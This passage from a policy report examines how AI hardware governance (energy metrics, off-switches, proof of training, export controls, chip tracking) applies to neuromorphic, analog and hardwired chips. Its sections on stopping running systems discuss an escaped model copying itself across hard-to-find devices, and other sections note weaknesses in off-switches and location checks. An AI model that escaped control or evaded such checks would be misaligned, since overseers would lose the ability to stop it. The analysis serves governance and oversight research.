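Kashif and colleagues argue that counting operations could miss capable neuromorphic systems. They say such systems could also break two other assumptions in current rules: that auditors can inspect fixed weights, and that developers can list the training data. A chip that learns continuously from its surroundings has neither fixed weights nor a finished dataset.

They propose that makers publish the energy their chips use to produce one output on a standard test. They also recommend measuring energy and delay per token, and illustrate this with a 3-billion-weight language model:

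| Hardware | Power per card | Tokens per second per card | Energy per token | Delay per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia H100, one user | 700 watts | 406 | 1.72 joules | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Sixteen NorthPole cards, 28 users | 42 watts | 1,772 | 0.024 joules | 1.0 millisecond |

The figures give little support for using energy to measure risk. Both machines run essentially the same model, which can give the same dangerous advice on either, yet the energy per token differs 73-fold. Part of that gap comes from the number of users, since serving 28 people at once might cut the H100's energy per token by a factor of up to 28. A developer could therefore greatly change its measured risk without altering the model.

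NorthPole is also an odd example of a chip that can't be tracked by counting operations, because it needs about the same number of multiplications per token as a GPU running the same model.

Low energy use per token could make a system more dangerous, because an operator can run more copies on the same power. At the measured rates, one megawatt would produce about 580,000 tokens a second on H100s and 42 million on NorthPole cards. Inspectors who knew how much power a site drew could use energy per token to estimate its output. Delay per token matters for tasks that depend on speed, but a slow model can still design a weapon.

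Another of their proposals suits self-training hardware better. Many neuromorphic chips can signal when a learning rule changes a connection, so an operator could track

weight-change ratio = connections changed ÷ total connections

over a fixed period. If 10,000 of a million connections changed, the ratio would be 1%. A low, steady figure suggests a model that has mostly stopped learning, and a sudden jump could reveal new learning or tampering. The ratio doesn't show what the model learned, and one important change may matter more than thousands of trivial ones. It also misses changes outside the main weights, such as a new adapter on an HC1.

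### Which controls are feasible

Ansari's April 2026 paper examines 20 ways to govern AI hardware and rates how close each is to working. Some have several versions with different ratings.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' records, coarse power monitoring, inspections, refusing cloud access, export controls |
| Near-term | Checks on customers' identity, chip registries, location checks by software |
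| Needs research | Operation counters on chips, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches, remote disablement |
| Speculative | Requiring several parties to approve each training run, limits on links between chips built into the chips |

The methods an international treaty would most need are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, better training methods and new factories in other countries might have weakened the suppliers' control. The ratings are Ansari's own judgements from published work, not a survey of experts.

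The paper does not systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical computing. Many of the deployable methods would still work, since inspectors can visit buildings and cloud companies can close accounts whatever the hardware. The technical methods would transfer less well. Software that recognises AI training from how it uses a GPU's memory and arithmetic units has reached 95% accuracy in tests with cooperative users. It would need new training data for a spiking chip, and might be unable to distinguish training from use if the chip learned continuously.

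Proof of training depends even more on digital hardware. In the proposed schemes, a developer saves copies of the weights during training, and an inspector reruns selected parts of the training to check that one copy leads to the next. This wouldn't work with a device whose learned state can't be copied, because the inspector couldn't put a second device in the earlier state, and the original would have changed since then.

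#### Off-switches

Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small security blocks on a chip each control part of its essential circuitry. Each block has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and a regulator renews it by sending a signed licence. If the allowance runs out before a new licence arrives, the block stops its part of the chip. A shorter allowance would stop a dangerous system sooner, but a fault in the licensing service would then be more likely to shut down chips that people depended on.

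Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors and 0.75% of the HC1's 53 billion. A cheap sensor chip with 10 million transistors could fit only two blocks in 1% of its area, and two would be much easier to disable than 10,000. On an analog chip, the blocks could control the digital circuits around the arrays, but somebody with a good laboratory might connect the arrays to different circuits. A glass device would be especially vulnerable to this because its lasers and detectors are separate parts.

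No working version of these off-switches exists, and new circuits can't be added to chips already in use. Countries that import chips may also refuse to let a foreign government switch those chips off.

### How to stop a running system

Cutting the power stops every kind of hardware, at least for a while. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the dependable last resort for a monitored site, since the operator can cut power to all the chips from a single point. The operator would also have to disconnect the data centre's backup batteries and generators. What happens when the power returns depends on where the weights are stored.

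| Hardware | Weights on the chips after a power cut | What a permanent stop requires |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and wafers | Lost | Deleting every stored copy of the file |
| Hardwired chips | Intact | Collecting or destroying the chips, and securing the original file |
| Programmable analog chips | Intact in most designs | Overwriting the chips and deleting the file |
| Devices that trained themselves | Intact or lost, depending on the memory | Destroying or erasing the device, and finding any distilled copies |

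A GPU operator can switch off a misbehaving model and safely keep its file for investigators. If the model is locked, withholding the key prevents a restart. A chip with the model hardwired into it may start running it again as soon as someone restores the power. A manufacturer that has sold such chips also faces the recall problem described earlier.

The owner of a self-trained device could be reluctant to switch it off. If its memory needs power, switching it off destroys everything it learned, perhaps over years of training. An owner who only suspected a problem might wait for better evidence, whereas the owner of a digital model could pause it without losing much. Memory that kept its contents without power would remove this reason for delay.

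An escaped digital model is the hardest to stop permanently because nobody may know how many copies exist. Revoking licences would help only if every suitable chip required a licence. Otherwise investigators would have to trace the copies, get the machines' owners to erase them, and hope that no one had kept a copy.

#### One site or many devices

A single large site is easy to switch off if the people in charge are willing. It also gives them, or anyone who seizes the site, control of everything running there. Many cheap devices in different hands would avoid that concentration of power but would be very hard to stop. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one. For 1,000 devices, the chance of finding them all is

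0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000, and on average they would miss ten.

The danger from those ten devices depends on the hardware. If they are ordinary computers with a digital model, each can make more copies and the search starts again. If they are devices that trained themselves, they may still do harm, but they can't copy their weights to other machines. If they are hardwired cards that each hold a fiftieth of a large model, ten cards aren't enough to run it. Devices that are hard to find are therefore most dangerous when each can run the whole model and copy it to other machines.

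People can already do some damage with small models on cheap devices. Puri estimated that a disinformation, voice-cloning fraud or similar campaign would need no more than ten of Nvidia's old V100 chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Ordinary uses such as protein research and transcribing customer calls needed more computing power, so a limit low enough to stop these campaigns would also stop many legitimate users.

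Training can be spread out too. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. Such training has no single place where a regulator could shut it down. Devices that can't combine their weights couldn't train together this way.

### Export controls in late 2026

American export controls on AI chips depend mainly on a chip's performance, not its type. CSET's *A Growing Yard* explains that the rules list GPUs, tensor processors and custom chips, and that even a general-purpose processor would need a licence if it were fast enough. The rules can therefore cover wafers and custom accelerators.

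An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from avoiding export limits by using chips remotely in other countries, according to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary considers these countries unusually likely to divert chips elsewhere.

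The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That many would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect, so enforcement will depend heavily on companies checking their customers.

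Hardwired chips score low on this measure. At 17,000 tokens a second, the HC1 performs about

17,000 × (8 × 10⁹ weights) × 2 operations = 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

or 270 trillion. If its mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights counts as 4 bits on average, it scores about 1,100, a fourteenth of an H100's score, although it answers a single user far faster than Nvidia's newer H200. Its theoretical peak may be higher. A data centre could hold about 11,000 such cards before it reached the limit, and the limit applies only to chips that the rules already cover.

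The new rule also removed the previous administration's January 2025 control on exporting the weights of some AI models. If a model is hardwired into a chip, however, limiting exports of the chip also limits the spread of the model's weights.

Older control lists cover some unusual hardware by type. The British and European Union lists include "neural computers" and "optical computers" with no minimum speed. They define a neural computer as a device that imitates neurons and can change the strength and number of its hardware connections in response to earlier data. That definition fits a self-training chip well, but probably not the HC1. The corresponding American category has a subgroup for AI equipment, and licence applicants must state the equipment's total processing performance, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rules. For a spiking or analog machine, they would first have to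 decide what counts as an operation.

#### Tracking exported chips

Smuggling has weakened export controls on AI chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they had been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill in November, and that the March version gave the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that inspections would be optional and only "periodic", so owners could move chips before inspectors arrived.

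A chip's location could be checked by having it answer signals from computers at known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be less than 500 kilometres away. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could implement the measures in a chip-tracking bill. Nvidia's industry group had called them "potentially infeasible". The method would work for any chip with a protected digital key. An analog device would answer through its digital controller, but a smuggler might leave the controller behind and take the rest of the device.

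#### Proposed international agreements

No international agreement yet implements such a system. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals. Six include satellite surveillance, six include tracking chip production, and four include off-switches, but only one would control exports of chips not designed for AI. Their own analysis covers AI accelerators but not consumer graphics cards or general-purpose processors.

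They conclude that as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. Tracking new chips from the factory would reduce the need to search, because no new chips could reach a hidden site. For neuromorphic and analog chips, this would mean starting while few companies make them and including older factories, which current proposals mostly ignore.
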